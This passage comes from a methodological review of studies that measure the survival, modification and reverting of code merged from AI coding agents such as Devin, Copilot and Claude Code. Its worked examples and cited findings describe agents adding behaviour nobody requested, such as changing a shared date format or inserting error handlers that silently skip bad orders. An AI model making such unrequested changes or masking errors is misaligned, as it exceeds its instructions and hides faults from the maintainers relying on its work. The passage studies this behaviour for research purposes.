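| Security fix | 1.18 | 0.81 to 1.72 |
| Dependency update | 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.31 |
| Refactoring | 0.75 | 0.54 to 1.04 |
| New feature | 0.71 | 0.49 to 1.02 |
| Build or configuration | 0.58 | 0.34 to 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.68 |
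| Merge, release or version change | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.51 |

Bug fixes end few lines in either group, and formatting, configuration and release commits end fewer of the agents' lines. Agents' lines can therefore need more fixes without ending sooner overall.

The result for reverts is too uncertain to add much to the revert rates in earlier studies. The Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.57 to 3.54. The interval is probably so wide because one revert can remove hundreds of lines at once, so there are far fewer separate events than lines.

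Some of the extra bug fixing in agents' code may come from how Xia and Miller count, because they assign one purpose to each commit. If a developer fixes a bug and renames a variable in twenty other lines in the same commit, they count those twenty lines as changed by a bug fix too. Agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines. If agents rewrite more lines per fix than people do, agents' code would appear to need more fixing than it does.

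Results from two security scanners agree with the bug-fix results, however, and do not depend on who fixes which code. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per changed line of source code as people's commits did, and 1.51 times as many serious warnings. They also introduced 1.10 times as many known vulnerabilities per changed line in the files that list a project's outside libraries.

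Xia and Miller identify an agent's commits by the author name, email address or signature, so they probably count much of Codex's unsigned work as human.

Xia and Miller found that agents' commits made nearly half of all the changes that ended agents' lines. Rahman and colleagues found a much lower share, 12.3%, but they counted commits, while Xia and Miller counted lines. The two results are compatible if agents make fewer but larger changes. Xia and Miller's later study period may also explain some of the difference, as agents were doing more of the work by 2026.

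### Unreviewed merges and the growing share of agents' code

Xia and Miller also asked why agents' lines fare worse in some projects than in others. They estimated a hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and compared it with six project characteristics. The clearest link was with the share of pull requests merged without review. The agents' hazard ratio was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points in that share.

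If the hazard ratio is 1.0 in a project that merges 20% of its pull requests without review, we would expect about 1.3 in a similar project that merges 70% without review. This ratio covers modifications of every kind, so the higher value does not show that agents' code in the second project needs more bug fixes.

One possible reason is that reviewers catch problems in agents' code that would otherwise surface later. Another is that projects without review make the same changes after the merge instead of before it. For example, if a developer merges the code and asks for clearer names in the export the next day, the renaming ends dozens of merged lines, whereas the same renaming during review would have ended none. This difference in timing would raise the hazard ratio only if agents' pull requests get more such requests than people's do.

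The link is also statistically weak. The estimated hazard ratio is 1.75 times as high in a project where no merged pull requests were reviewed as in one where all were, but the interval of 1.01 to 3.04 barely excludes no effect. All six characteristics together explain 6% of the variation between projects. The rate of unreviewed merges covers everyone's pull requests, so it does not measure how often a project reviewed its agents' work.

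Xia and Miller write that weaker testing has an association in the same direction as missing review, although not a significant one. But their estimate is in the opposite direction. Projects where test files made up a larger share of the changed files had higher hazard ratios for agents, with a multiplier of 1.90 (0.85 to 4.26). The interval is too wide to show whether testing helps.

A separate analysis followed each project month by month. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. In a project where 20% of commits are corrective, that would mean an increase to about 21%. The odds for commits by people rose by a similar amount, 8.6%, so the increase did not come only from agents correcting their own work.

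Agents' code may create more repair work, but other explanations could also fit that pattern. Xia and Miller adjust for the number of commits and each project's usual rate of corrections, but do not mention adjusting for the project's age or the calendar month. Agents' share of the code tends to grow over time. If a project also gets more bug reports as it gains users, both numbers would rise together even if agents' code were no worse.

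### Why lifespan is a poor guide to quality

Lines can end early for reasons other than faults. If the company merges the export and then decides to add a column for the delivery address, the agent may have to rewrite the line that assembles each row, even though the old line did what the company wanted at the time. Rahman and colleagues count any edit to a line as a modification, however trivial, and also count a block of code as modified if somebody moves it without changing it. Harding similarly notes that churn can come from indecision about the product and is "far from" a pure sign of bad code.

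Lines can also last because nobody revisits them. According to LeadDev, GitClear found that changes to code that had gone untouched for more than 12 months have fallen by 74% since 2023.

This matters especially for unwanted extra behaviour, because people tend to remove it only when they notice it. The changed date format lasted one night because it made the accounting software reject every invoice. If the agent had instead added an unrequested error handler that skips any order it cannot read, the export would still run and the file would look normal, but a few orders would be missing. The handler could stay in the code for years, and a survival study would count its lines among the agent's most durable.

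Code that suppresses errors or unexpected input without dealing with the cause seems to be getting more common. LeadDev reports that GitClear found 47% more of this "error masking" in 2026 than in its base year. Harding told LeadDev that maintainers eventually have to work out which error handling is there for a reason and which the AI added as a shortcut. Some of this code may have been requested, since GitClear's count does not record what people asked for.

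Even when a developer removes an unwanted extra, the purpose assigned to the commit may not show that the code was unwanted. If a developer deleted the error handler with the message "Fix missing orders in export", Xia and Miller's rules would probably class the commit as a bug fix. With the message "Simplify export code", the same deletion would probably count as refactoring. Xia and Miller have no category for code that a project removed because nobody had asked for it.

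## Why do studies of line survival disagree?

Studies of how long agents' lines of code last have reached three different answers. Popescu and colleagues found that people's code lasts slightly longer, Xia and Miller found no clear difference, and Rahman and colleagues found that lines from supervised assistants last longer. The studies followed different code and measured its survival differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

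In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues reanalysed the data from their earlier study in 88 ways, an approach called specification curve analysis. The data covered 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 AIDev repositories. Half of the analyses compared people's lines with those of supervised assistants (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), and half compared them with Devin's. The choice of method rarely changed the direction of the result for supervised assistants, but the result for Devin depended on the method used.

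### Following a line after the merge

A line can move without changing. Suppose the company renames the export file a month after it merges the agent's pull request. Git can follow the hundred lines to the renamed file, but a simpler program that looks for each line at its original position finds no file there and records a hundred deletions.

Rahman and colleagues tracked the same 276,314 lines in two ways: by position, and by following each line through moves and renames. Tracking by position recorded 64.5% of the lines written by people as modified, but the other method recorded only 29.0%. One of the researchers then read the histories of about 300 lines and found that only 36% of the modifications recorded by position had really happened, compared with 99% of those recorded by the other method.

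These false modifications were more common in people's code than in Devin's, which distorted the comparison more than an equal rate would have. Tracking lines by position therefore gave Devin a hazard ratio of 0.99, while following the lines themselves gave 1.29. Neither figure differs significantly from 1.

### Copied-in libraries

Projects sometimes copy an outside library into their own repository, which programmers call vendoring. If a developer at the company copies in a spreadsheet library of 50,000 lines and replaces it with a newer version two months later, a survival study could record tens of thousands of lines as short-lived human code, although nobody at the company wrote them. Files that a tool generates cause the same problem, because the tool may rewrite the whole file each time it runs.

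The data contain 205,180 lines in vendored or generated files. People's pull requests added 96% of them, and most are in a single file. When Rahman and colleagues included these files in their earlier study and counted every line equally, the share of people's lines that had changed by the end of 2025 rose from 30.1% to 50.3%. The share of agents' lines that had changed stayed at about 23%.

Including these files in the re-analysis lowered the hazard ratios across all repositories from about 0.9 to below 0.4, for both Devin and the supervised assistants. Agents' lines then seemed to change at less than half the rate of people's, mainly because a few projects had regenerated their bundled files.

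### One very large pull request

A single large change can dominate a count of lines. Suppose an agent merges one pull request of 10,000 lines and nine of 100 lines each. Nobody edits the large one, but developers later modify half of the lines in each of the others. The share of modified code then depends on what the study counts:

```text
Each line counts once:          450 ÷ 10,900         =  4%
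Each pull request counts once:  (0% + 9 × 50%) ÷ 10  = 45%
```

Both figures are correct. The 4% describes the agent's code as a whole, and the 45% describes its average pull request. Researchers count each pull request equally by weighting each line by one divided by the number of lines in its pull request.

Devin's code is almost as lopsided. One pull request to a project called pdfme added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data, and only 4.8% of the lines it added changed. Outside Devin's five largest pull requests, 37.5% of lines changed. Across all repositories, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when each line counted once and 1.19 when each pull request counted once. Leaving out the pdfme pull request raised the per-line ratio from 0.90 to 1.42, so Devin's lines appeared to last less long than people's instead of longer. None of these ratios is statistically significant.

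Estimates for agents with few pull requests can change even more. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues counted each pull request once and estimated a hazard ratio of 1.81 for Cursor. The re-analysis, which counted each line once and used a better tracker, gave 0.38. Cursor has only 44 pull requests in the data, and one of them added 26% of Cursor's lines. Both uncertainty ranges include 1.

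Studies can also count blocks of consecutive added lines, which gives small edits more influence. In the company's pull request, the changed date format is one line among more than a hundred, so restoring the old format would barely change a line count. In a block count, that line counts as much as the whole export file. Devin's hazard ratio for blocks was a statistically significant 1.56.

### What counts as a modification

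If a developer renames `customer` to `client` throughout the export, most studies count every line that contains the name as modified. Rahman and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of a modified line, which counts only edits that alter the structure of the code, such as adding a condition. It ignores changes to names, values and layout.

The two definitions can give very different counts. To make an automated check pass, one commit in the lingo.dev project restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. This counts as 128 modifications under the usual definition but 17 under the stricter one.

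The stricter definition never reversed the direction of a result, but it sometimes changed whether a difference was statistically significant. Within repositories, the hazard ratio for supervised assistants was 0.81 (not significant) under the usual definition and 0.72 (significant) under the stricter one.

A stricter definition is not always better, though. Restoring the company's old date format changes only a value, so the stricter definition would exclude it, even though it repairs the one change that nobody had requested.

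### Comparing across or within projects

Of the 215 repositories, 150 contain code from supervised assistants and 31 contain code from Devin, but only 10 contain both. Comparing the two across all repositories therefore partly means comparing different projects.

Results vary widely between projects. In the weave project, 17% of lines written by supervised assistants changed, compared with 93% of lines written by people. In mini-qr, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the agents had added only 30 lines.

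Devin's hazard ratio shows how much the choice of projects matters. When each line counted once, it was 0.90 across all repositories. It fell to 0.62 across the 31 repositories that contain both Devin's and people's code, and rose to 1.06 when lines were compared only with others from the same repository.

Comparing within repositories is fairer but leaves fewer projects to study. The 95% confidence interval around Devin's 1.06 runs from 0.41 to 2.08. With 31 repositories, the researchers could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the rate of people's lines.

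### Why a hundred lines can be one piece of evidence

If a company drops an export feature, one commit might delete a hundred lines. A standard calculation treats each line as independent, so it counts that single decision as a hundred separate pieces of evidence and overstates the amount of evidence.

Clustering corrects for this. It adds up how far each repository's lines depart from the model's predictions, then measures how much these totals vary between repositories. If a repository's lines tend to end together, the totals vary more and the confidence interval widens. The hazard ratio stays the same.

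Accounting for clustering by repository can make a confidence interval much wider. Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91 if lines are treated as independent, which makes the difference look certain. With clustering, the interval is 0.43 to 1.89, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

On the model's logarithmic scale, the clustered interval is nearly 50 times as wide as the unclustered one. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so the 466,390 lines in this comparison contain about as much information as 200 independent lines.

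### How long to follow the code

When a study has a fixed end date, requiring longer follow-up excludes more of the recent pull requests. When Rahman and colleagues required at least eight months of follow-up, they lost 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the one to pdfme, and Devin's hazard ratio across repositories rose from 0.90 to 1.70. The ratio was still 1.72 when they followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, so the rise came from the pull requests that dropped out, not from the longer follow-up.

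Choosing a period after seeing the results can also mislead. The survival curves suggested that people modified Devin's lines unusually soon, and in the first week the hazard ratio within repositories was 1.72 and statistically significant. The researchers then randomly split the repositories in half five times, each time using one half to choose the early period and the other to test it. The effect never reappeared, so the higher modification rate that their earlier study found for Devin in the first two weeks may be due to chance.

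### The verdicts

The table covers every analysis. Each cell gives the number of analyses that found longer survival, no clear difference and sooner modification, in that order. An analysis counts as "longer" if its whole confidence interval is below 1, and as "sooner" if the whole interval is above 1.

| Agents | Comparison | Lines treated as independent | Clustered by pull request | Clustered by repository |
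|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised assistants | Across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised assistants | Within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin | Across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin | Within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 20 / 1 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

For supervised assistants, 42 of the 44 hazard ratios are below 1, and 24 remain significant with clustering by repository. The two ratios that are not below 1 both come from analyses that count blocks and track them by position, the method whose recorded modifications were mostly false.

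When lines are treated as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses across repositories find that Devin's lines changed sooner. With clustering by repository, only three do, and all three count blocks. With the same clustering, no analysis within repositories finds a difference.

When researchers run 88 analyses on the same code, some will probably look significant by chance, and these results tend to occur together because the analyses overlap. The researchers therefore randomly shuffled the agent and human labels among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. Any difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance, since the labels no longer indicate who wrote the code.

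Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many "longer" verdicts as supervised assistants had, both across and within repositories. By contrast, about 35% of the shuffles produced at least three "sooner" verdicts for Devin across repositories. Even the 15 verdicts found when lines are treated as independent are not very unusual, because about 9% of the shuffles produced at least that many.

The result for supervised assistants comes mostly from Copilot, whose lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 within repositories and were the only ones to differ significantly from people's. The result may also partly reflect when projects merged the code, which the 88 analyses do not adjust for. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues compared pull requests merged in the same month within the same repository, and the hazard ratio for supervised assistants rose from 0.76 to 0.96. That estimate is imprecise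 because few repositories had both kinds of pull request in the same month, but the difference may be small or absent.

### Five published designs on the same code

Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five other studies to their own data, as closely as the data allowed, and looked for one choice that would change each result.

| Study | Published result | Result on the shared data | Effect of changing one choice |
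|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | People's code lasts slightly longer than every agent's | After three weeks, more of Devin's, Claude Code's and Cursor's lines had changed than people's, but fewer of Codex's and Copilot's | Within repositories, only Copilot differs, and its lines last longer |
| Kraishan | Claude Code has the least churn, and Copilot and Cursor have less than people | Copilot and Codex have slightly less churn than people | Within repositories, no agent differs |
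| Xia and Miller | Agents' lines end at about the same rate as people's (1.11) but need more corrections (1.49) | No clear difference in the overall rate (0.92) | The ratio for corrections is 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from language models |
| Sawada and colleagues | People make about 83% of later commits to agents' files | 88% | The share depends on the unit and the period |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | The odds of a verified fix are 1.62 times as high for agents | The odds of any modification are 0.86 times as high | Devin's higher modification rate reverses in the repositories it shares with people |

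The researchers conclude that a single choice changes the main result of every study design. This is convincing for the studies by Popescu and colleagues and by Kraishan, because most of the differences they reported between agents and people disappear when the two are compared within the same repository.

This explanation is less convincing for the other three studies. In both versions of the Sawada study, people do most of the later work on agents' files. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had already compared code within repositories, and the data contain no verified fixes with which to test their main result. Neither ratio for corrections differs significantly from 1, and the re-run's keyword rules matched human labels much less well than Xia and Miller's classifier did.

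Kraishan's ranking also depends on dividing each pull request's count of later commits by its size, a choice that the re-run did not vary. This gave medians of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. At the median sizes of 495 and 52 lines, these rates correspond to roughly 2.5 and 2.8 commits, so Claude Code's apparent advantage comes almost entirely from dividing by size.

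### A checklist for future studies

Rahman and colleagues end with ten recommendations, shortened here:

1. Follow each line through moves and renames, and check every recorded modification in its diff.
2. Remove vendored and generated files, follow all the remaining lines, and report results both per line and per pull request. State how much of the code comes from the largest pull requests.
3. Report deletions, content changes and whitespace edits separately, and test a definition that ignores names, values and layout.
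4. Use language models rather than keywords to classify the reasons for changes, and check them against human labels.
5. Compare code within repositories, and report how many repositories contribute and how small a difference the study could detect.
6. Cluster the errors by repository, and test a set of analyses against shuffled labels.
7. State how long the study followed the code and which pull requests this includes, and repeat the analysis with a longer period.
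8. Explain how the study decides whether a person or an agent made a later change.
9. Check whether the hazard ratio changes over time, and choose any special periods in advance or test them on other repositories.
10. Publish the results of all reasonable combinations of choices, not just one.

The choices that most affect survival results are the files and weighting used, comparison within repositories, clustering, and the length of follow-up. Each of these on its own changed either Devin's hazard ratio or the conclusion about Devin.

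### Limits of the re-analysis

The 88 analyses can show that method affects the result, but they all use the same code, so the 44 results that agree about supervised assistants are not independent. The analyses cover only AIDev pull requests merged between December 2024 and July 2025. Projects reject agents' pull requests more often than people's, so the agents' code in the data was selected more strictly than people's.

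Few repositories contain both human-written code and code from a particular agent: 63 for Codex, 53 for Copilot, 31 for Devin, 16 for Cursor and 13 for Claude Code. The results for Cursor and Claude Code are too uncertain to interpret. Devin is the only agent in its group, so its results may not apply to other autonomous agents.

An estimated 5.5% of a sample of 200 supposedly human pull requests had visible signs of AI help that AIDev had missed. The researchers recalculated the hazard ratios across repositories with up to 8.9% hidden agent code. The ratios stayed below 1 under every assumption they tried, but this kind of check can't measure AI help that leaves no trace.

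Adding newer pull requests from the same projects would not solve the shortage of data on Devin. From January to June 2026, Devin opened 780 pull requests in only six of the 215 repositories, and 724 of those pull requests went to one repository.

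## How is a cause assigned to a revert, and where does that go wrong?

Survival curves and revert counts show when a project changed an agent's code, but not why. To find out whether the agent added something nobody wanted, someone has to read the records around each revert and label its cause. Researchers call this coding, and the person who does it a coder. Coding is slow, and it is often inconclusive because the records may lack both the reason for the revert and the request the agent was given.

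### The evidence

Suppose the company reverted the CSV export because of the changed date format. The table shows what a coder might find.

| Evidence | Example | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Revert message | "Revert export, invoices rejected" | Often only Git's standard text |
| Linked issue | The original request, or a bug report from the accounts department | A bug report may describe the symptom without the cause |
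| Discussion | "Why did this touch the date format?" | Missing when a project merges without review |
| Failing test | The invoice test fails from the merge onwards | Shows that something broke, not whether anyone had asked for it |
| Relanded version | The same export without the date-format line | Exists only if the project merges the change again |

The relanded version is probably the most informative of these records, because it shows what the project accepted. If it is identical to the original, the company probably just postponed the release. If it has a new row of headings, the first version was probably reverted because it lacked them. The coder still has to check the other records, since a developer may have made improvements unrelated to the revert before merging the export again.

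A single record is usually not enough to explain why a change was made. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined the records connected with 63 commits from five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need behind it was more often in issues and pull requests. For example, one commit in OkHttp, a library for sending web requests, had the message "Dropping ALPN support". Developers had described the reason, an Android bug that could crash programs, in a code comment and two issues.

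Sun and colleagues also built a tool, Argus, that uses a language model to collect the sentences that explain a change. It found 93.2% of them, but only 51.4% of the sentences it selected explained the change. A coder could use such a tool to gather evidence but would still have to read the selected sentences.

### A procedure for assigning causes

When classifying the cause of a revert, it is better to start with the original request than with the revert message. The message may show what went wrong, but not whether anyone asked for the part of the change that caused it.

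1. **Recover the request.** Find the issue or prompt that the agent received, and any standing instructions in the repository. Use only text from before the agent finished the change, because later comments may reflect hindsight.
2. **Match the change to the request.** Split the agent's change into parts and note which of them the request covers. Code that the requested feature needs, such as an import statement, counts as requested even if nobody mentioned it. Also list anything in the request that the agent left out, since a missing part can't appear in the revert's diff.
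3. **Compare the versions.** Check which parts the revert removed, and which came back in a relanded version.
4. **Look for the reason** in the revert message, issues, discussion and tests.
5. **Label each part** as *extra* (unwanted extra behaviour), *missing*, *broken* or, if the project removed it for some other reason, *unrelated to quality*. If the evidence does not settle the matter, the label is *unknown*.
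6. **Record the trigger,** meaning the part that led the project to revert the change, if the evidence identifies it.
7. **Repeat the labelling** with a second coder who has not seen the first coder's labels.

Suppose the original issue for the CSV export asks for a button that exports the orders as a CSV file with column headings. The agent makes all three mistakes from the earlier examples: it changes the date format, leaves out the headings and mishandles commas in company names. The next morning, a maintainer reverts the whole pull request with the message "Accounting has rejected every invoice since this merge". The company relands a corrected version three days later.

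| Part | Requested? | In the relanded version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export button | Yes | Unchanged | Unrelated to quality |
| Code that writes the file | Yes | Puts company names in quotation marks | Broken |
| New date format | No | Left out | Extra |
| Column headings | Yes | Added | Missing |

The button worked, and the company removed it only because it was in the same pull request. The revert message suggests that the date format triggered the revert. The other two faults were real, but the company might have kept the export and corrected them in follow-up fixes.

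The way a study counts these labels affects its results. Recording only the trigger makes this revert one case of unwanted extra behaviour, while counting every fault gives three, only one of which is unwanted extra behaviour. If the company had never relanded the export, a coder might not have noticed the headings or the commas.

### Reverts with no stated reason

Researchers had trouble assigning causes to reverts well before coding agents existed. Wen and colleagues read 500 commits in which a developer seemed to be correcting their own previous commit within five minutes, and 58 of these were reverts. The reasons the researchers could identify included bugs, failing tests and changes committed by mistake. In many cases they found no reason, even after reading both the code changes and the commit messages.

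A larger study, *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025), set out to collect changes that were definitely faulty, starting from 6,257 reverted commits in 22 C and C++ projects. GPT-4o read the commit messages and code and judged three times whether each revert followed a failed fix, a new bug or something else. The study kept only the 3,164 commits, about half, for which all three answers indicated a fault. Most of the others were excluded because nobody had explained the revert clearly enough.

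Causes can be just as hard to assign for agents' work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests and could not assign a cause to 117 of them (33.1%), often because they were closed without a comment. These pull requests were never merged, so the figure does not show how many reverts lack an identifiable cause.

Leaving out reverts with no stated reason can skew the results unless developers explain every kind of revert equally often, which seems unlikely. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) found that developers sometimes omit the reason when it is common sense or the change explains itself. A maintainer who reverts a change after a day of rejected invoices will probably mention them, while someone who deletes an unrequested settings page may think the reason is obvious and leave it out.

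Reporting the unknown cases is therefore better than dropping them. Suppose coders find that 10 of 100 reverts involved an extra and can't explain another 40. If they drop those 40, they report that 17% of reverts involved an extra (10 of 60). The true share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how many of the 40 involved one.

### Reverts unrelated to quality

Shimagaki and colleagues distinguished internal reasons for reverting, such as compilation errors, from external ones, such as a feature that turned out to be unnecessary. They concluded that Sony Mobile could reduce internal reverts if developers paid more attention to their own changes, but that reducing external reverts would require the company to communicate better with its partners or work out requirements with them more carefully.

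The mix of reasons varied widely between their projects. The data from Yan and colleagues cover only one kind of reason, but its share also varied by project. Their tool marked between 16% (in Hive, a data warehouse) and 55% (in Eclipse JDT, a set of programming tools) of a project's reverted commits as having introduced a defect. A share measured in one project is therefore weak evidence about the share in another.

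Reverts for broken builds are harder to classify than reverts for postponed releases, because the same message, "Revert, build broken", might be used for different causes. If the build server ran out of disk space just after the merge, a maintainer might revert a working export while looking for the cause. If the build failed because the agent had added a library nobody requested, the cause was an extra.

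A maintainer might also remove a feature as "unnecessary" either because the customer who requested it no longer needs it or because the agent added it without being asked. Only the original request distinguishes the two. Projects also revert changes that break a formatting rule or that a later change has replaced. Such reasons are common before the merge too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* attributed 31.2% of the declined pull requests to causes such as duplicates, inactivity and replacement by another change.

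### When one revert removes several parts

Programmers call a commit tangled when it combines unrelated changes, such as a bug fix and a new feature. An agent's change is usually tangled when it includes an unwanted extra alongside the requested work. Reverting the change removes both, so the revert alone doesn't show which part the maintainers objected to.

Researchers often exclude tangled commits so they can match each reason to a single change. Sun and colleagues removed 52 such commits before drawing their sample. Nam and colleagues kept only commits that changed one function in one file, which would exclude the CSV export because it also edits the settings file. Both filters suit those studies, but using them to study unwanted extras would discard many of the relevant cases.

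Partial reverts give clearer evidence because a maintainer has separated the unwanted part from the rest. If the company restores the old date format and keeps the export, the coder knows which part it rejected. Searches for Git's standard revert message miss many partial reverts. In the ten projects Yan and colleagues studied, such a search found only about a third of the reverted commits.

### When the request is missing or unclear

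Developers often give an agent its task in a chat window or terminal, and the text may never reach the repository. The person coding the cause of a revert then has only the pull request's title and description, which the agent may have written. If the description lists "standardise date format" among the changes, the coder could easily assume the developer asked for it.

A developer may have requested a change even if the public record doesn't show it. They may have asked for year-first dates in the chat, or the repository may contain a standing instruction to use that format everywhere. In either case, the agent did as it was told, and the fault was in the instruction, which conflicted with the accounting software. If the coder knows that part of the conversation is missing, *unknown* is a safer label for the date format than *extra*.

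Even a complete request can be ambiguous. Suppose the issue asks for "an export that works with our other systems". One coder might label the new date format broken, as a failed attempt to meet that requirement. Another might label it extra, reasoning that a request for an export didn't permit the agent to change settings for the whole application. Both readings are reasonable, so the coders need a written rule for such cases before they start.

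### Why the usual categories hide unwanted extras

Most studies of why code changes do not try to recover the request. They sort later commits into categories of maintenance instead. Rahman and colleagues use four:

- **Corrective** changes fix a defect.
- **Perfective** changes improve existing functions.
- **Adaptive** changes add functions or adapt the software to new requirements.
- **Preventive** changes guard against future problems.

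The boundaries between categories of change are not fixed. Kim, Meng and Zhang's textbook chapter *Software Evolution* defines perfective changes as those that expand a system's requirements. Rahman and colleagues likewise counted new functions as perfective in their first study, but moved them to adaptive in their second.

Like Xia and Miller's categories, all four describe what the later commit was for, not whether anyone had asked for the code that it removed. If the company restores its old date format, the category will depend largely on how the developer words the message:

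| Commit message | Likely category |
|---|---|
| "Fix rejected invoices" | Corrective |
| "Clean up date settings" | Perfective |
| "Use the date format that accounting now requires" | Adaptive |
| "Keep exports from altering shared settings" | Preventive |
| Git's standard message, which quotes the title "Add CSV export" | Unclear, as a keyword search may match "Add" and record a new function |

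Bug-fix counts include some changes that undo earlier work. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) examined bug fixes that touched previously refactored code, meaning code that someone had reorganised without intending to change what it did. In 9% of cases, the fix restored the code to its earlier state, but none of these fixes was marked as a revert. In Hive, for example, a developer switched a variable to a newer timestamp type, and a later bug fix switched it back to keep the software compatible with older versions.

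Wen and colleagues devised their own categories, but still split unwanted additions between two of them. They put the removal of unnecessary code under refactoring and clean-up, and unintended changes under reverts. Omissions had their own category, which was the largest, with 165 of the 458 commits that actually corrected the previous one. Those 458 commits fixed mistakes that people noticed within minutes, so the proportions may be quite different for agents' merged changes.

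Nam and colleagues' rubric would also put the extras in different categories. The date format would probably count as a new bug because it stopped the invoices. An unrequested feature that worked correctly would fall under "other", and they would discard it.

Many commits labelled as bug fixes are not bug fixes. For *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), three developers re-examined 197 commits that an earlier study had automatically labelled as bug fixes, and judged that 71 (36%) were not. Many of the 71 changed what the software did, and one had the message "some fixes on comments". A high number of labelled bug fixes in agents' code therefore can't show how often agents exceeded their instructions.

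### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two coders can agree on most reverts and still disagree about the cases that matter. Suppose each reads the same 100 reverts and labels 10 as extras, but only five of their choices overlap. They also agree that 85 are not extras, so their labels match on 90% of the reverts, even though each coder rejects half of the extras the other found.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

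```text
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
```

If each coder labeled 10% of the reverts "extra" at random, both would say "extra" in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and "not extra" in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). They would therefore agree by chance in 82% of cases, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

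Rahman and colleagues checked whether a program could recognise edits that altered the structure of the code. It agreed with a person in 93.7% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.60. Most of the edits were structural, so the two would often have agreed by chance.

People find it hard to agree on the reasons for code changes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, two coders gave different labels to 44% of the commits, although some of the labels differed only in wording, such as "unnecessary code" and "unneeded code". *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) coded the reasons projects had declined agents' pull requests, such as redundant or unwanted changes. After the first 50, the two coders had a kappa of 0.55, so they discussed their disagreements and revised the categories.

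### Keyword rules and language models

Large studies include too many commits for people to read, so researchers classify them automatically. Rahman and colleagues compared the two main approaches, keyword rules and language models, on 5,303 commits that had modified lines written by agents or people. The keyword rules searched the commit messages for terms such as "fix". The three language models received each commit's message, file list and code changes. One of the researchers labelled 618 of the commits by hand to check the results.

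| Compared with the researcher's labels | Kappa |
|---|---:|
| Keyword rules | 0.38 |
| Each language model alone | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| The three models' labels combined | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| A second person, on 100 commits | 0.68 |

The language models' labels agreed with the researcher's about as well as another person's did. They agreed equally well when the models had only the commit messages, with a kappa of 0.68 to 0.74, so the models' advantage over the keyword rules came from how they interpreted the text.

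The keyword rules labeled too many commits corrective. They applied this label to 584 commits that all three models labeled adaptive or all three labeled perfective, compared with 57 errors in the other direction. The rules also labeled the lingo.dev commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines corrective because its title starts with "fix:", while two of the three models labeled it perfective.

These errors affected the comparison between agents and people. With keyword rules, Devin's code appeared to be modified for different reasons than people's code, but no difference appeared with any of the language models. After Rahman and colleagues corrected the models' combined labels for known errors, about 24% of the commits that modified code fixed a defect, whether the code came from Devin, the supervised assistants or people.

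A small error in a keyword rule can distort the results even more. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues counted "auth", short for authentication, as a sign of security work, which they classed as preventive. When they let keywords match inside longer words, "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" line. Security had the highest priority in their rules, so a commit called "Fix commas in export" would count as preventive if it had that line.

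| Commits labelled preventive | Whole words only | Inside longer words too |
|---|---:|---:|
| Those that modified agents' code | 3.9% | 29.7% |
| Those that modified people's code | 3.5% | 18.8% |

Both shares rose, presumably because commits that modify people's code can also have co-authors. But the gap between the groups grew from 0.4 to 10.9 percentage points. Anyone relying on the second column would have concluded that agents' code needs much more security work and testing.

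Language models avoid this kind of mistake, but they make others. All three models gave the same label to 521 of the 618 commits, and this label differed from the researcher's for 14% of those. When only two of the three agreed, their label matched the researcher's 54% of the time. A team with limited time could therefore have people read the commits on which the models disagree, plus a sample of the rest.

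Better classifiers alone would not identify code that nobody wanted, because Rahman and colleagues did not give the models the original requests and none of the four categories covers such code. Even a model whose labels matched the researcher's on every commit could classify the repaired date format as an ordinary bug fix.

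## How often was the cause something the agent added without being asked?

Nobody has measured how often projects revert merged agent changes because the agent added something without being asked. The closest figure comes from *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (2026), for which Oukay, Begoug and colleagues read 500 reverting commits and attributed 22.33% of them to "unintended side effects and overengineering". That category covers more than unrequested additions, and many of the commits may have been made before the agent's changes were merged.

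### Reasons for 500 reverting commits

Oukay and colleagues analysed 33,580 pull requests by Claude, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Codex, containing 86,315 commits. They found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of the pull requests, or about 890. The rate ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. They read 500 commits and grouped the causes into eight categories, divided into 25 themes.

The table lists the four most common categories. The examples are invented to show that each category could include unwanted extras as well as other faults.

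| Category | Share | An unwanted extra that might fit | Another fault that might fit |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Unintended side effects and overengineering | 22.33% | The agent changes the date format for the whole application | The requested export locks the orders table, so customers cannot check out |
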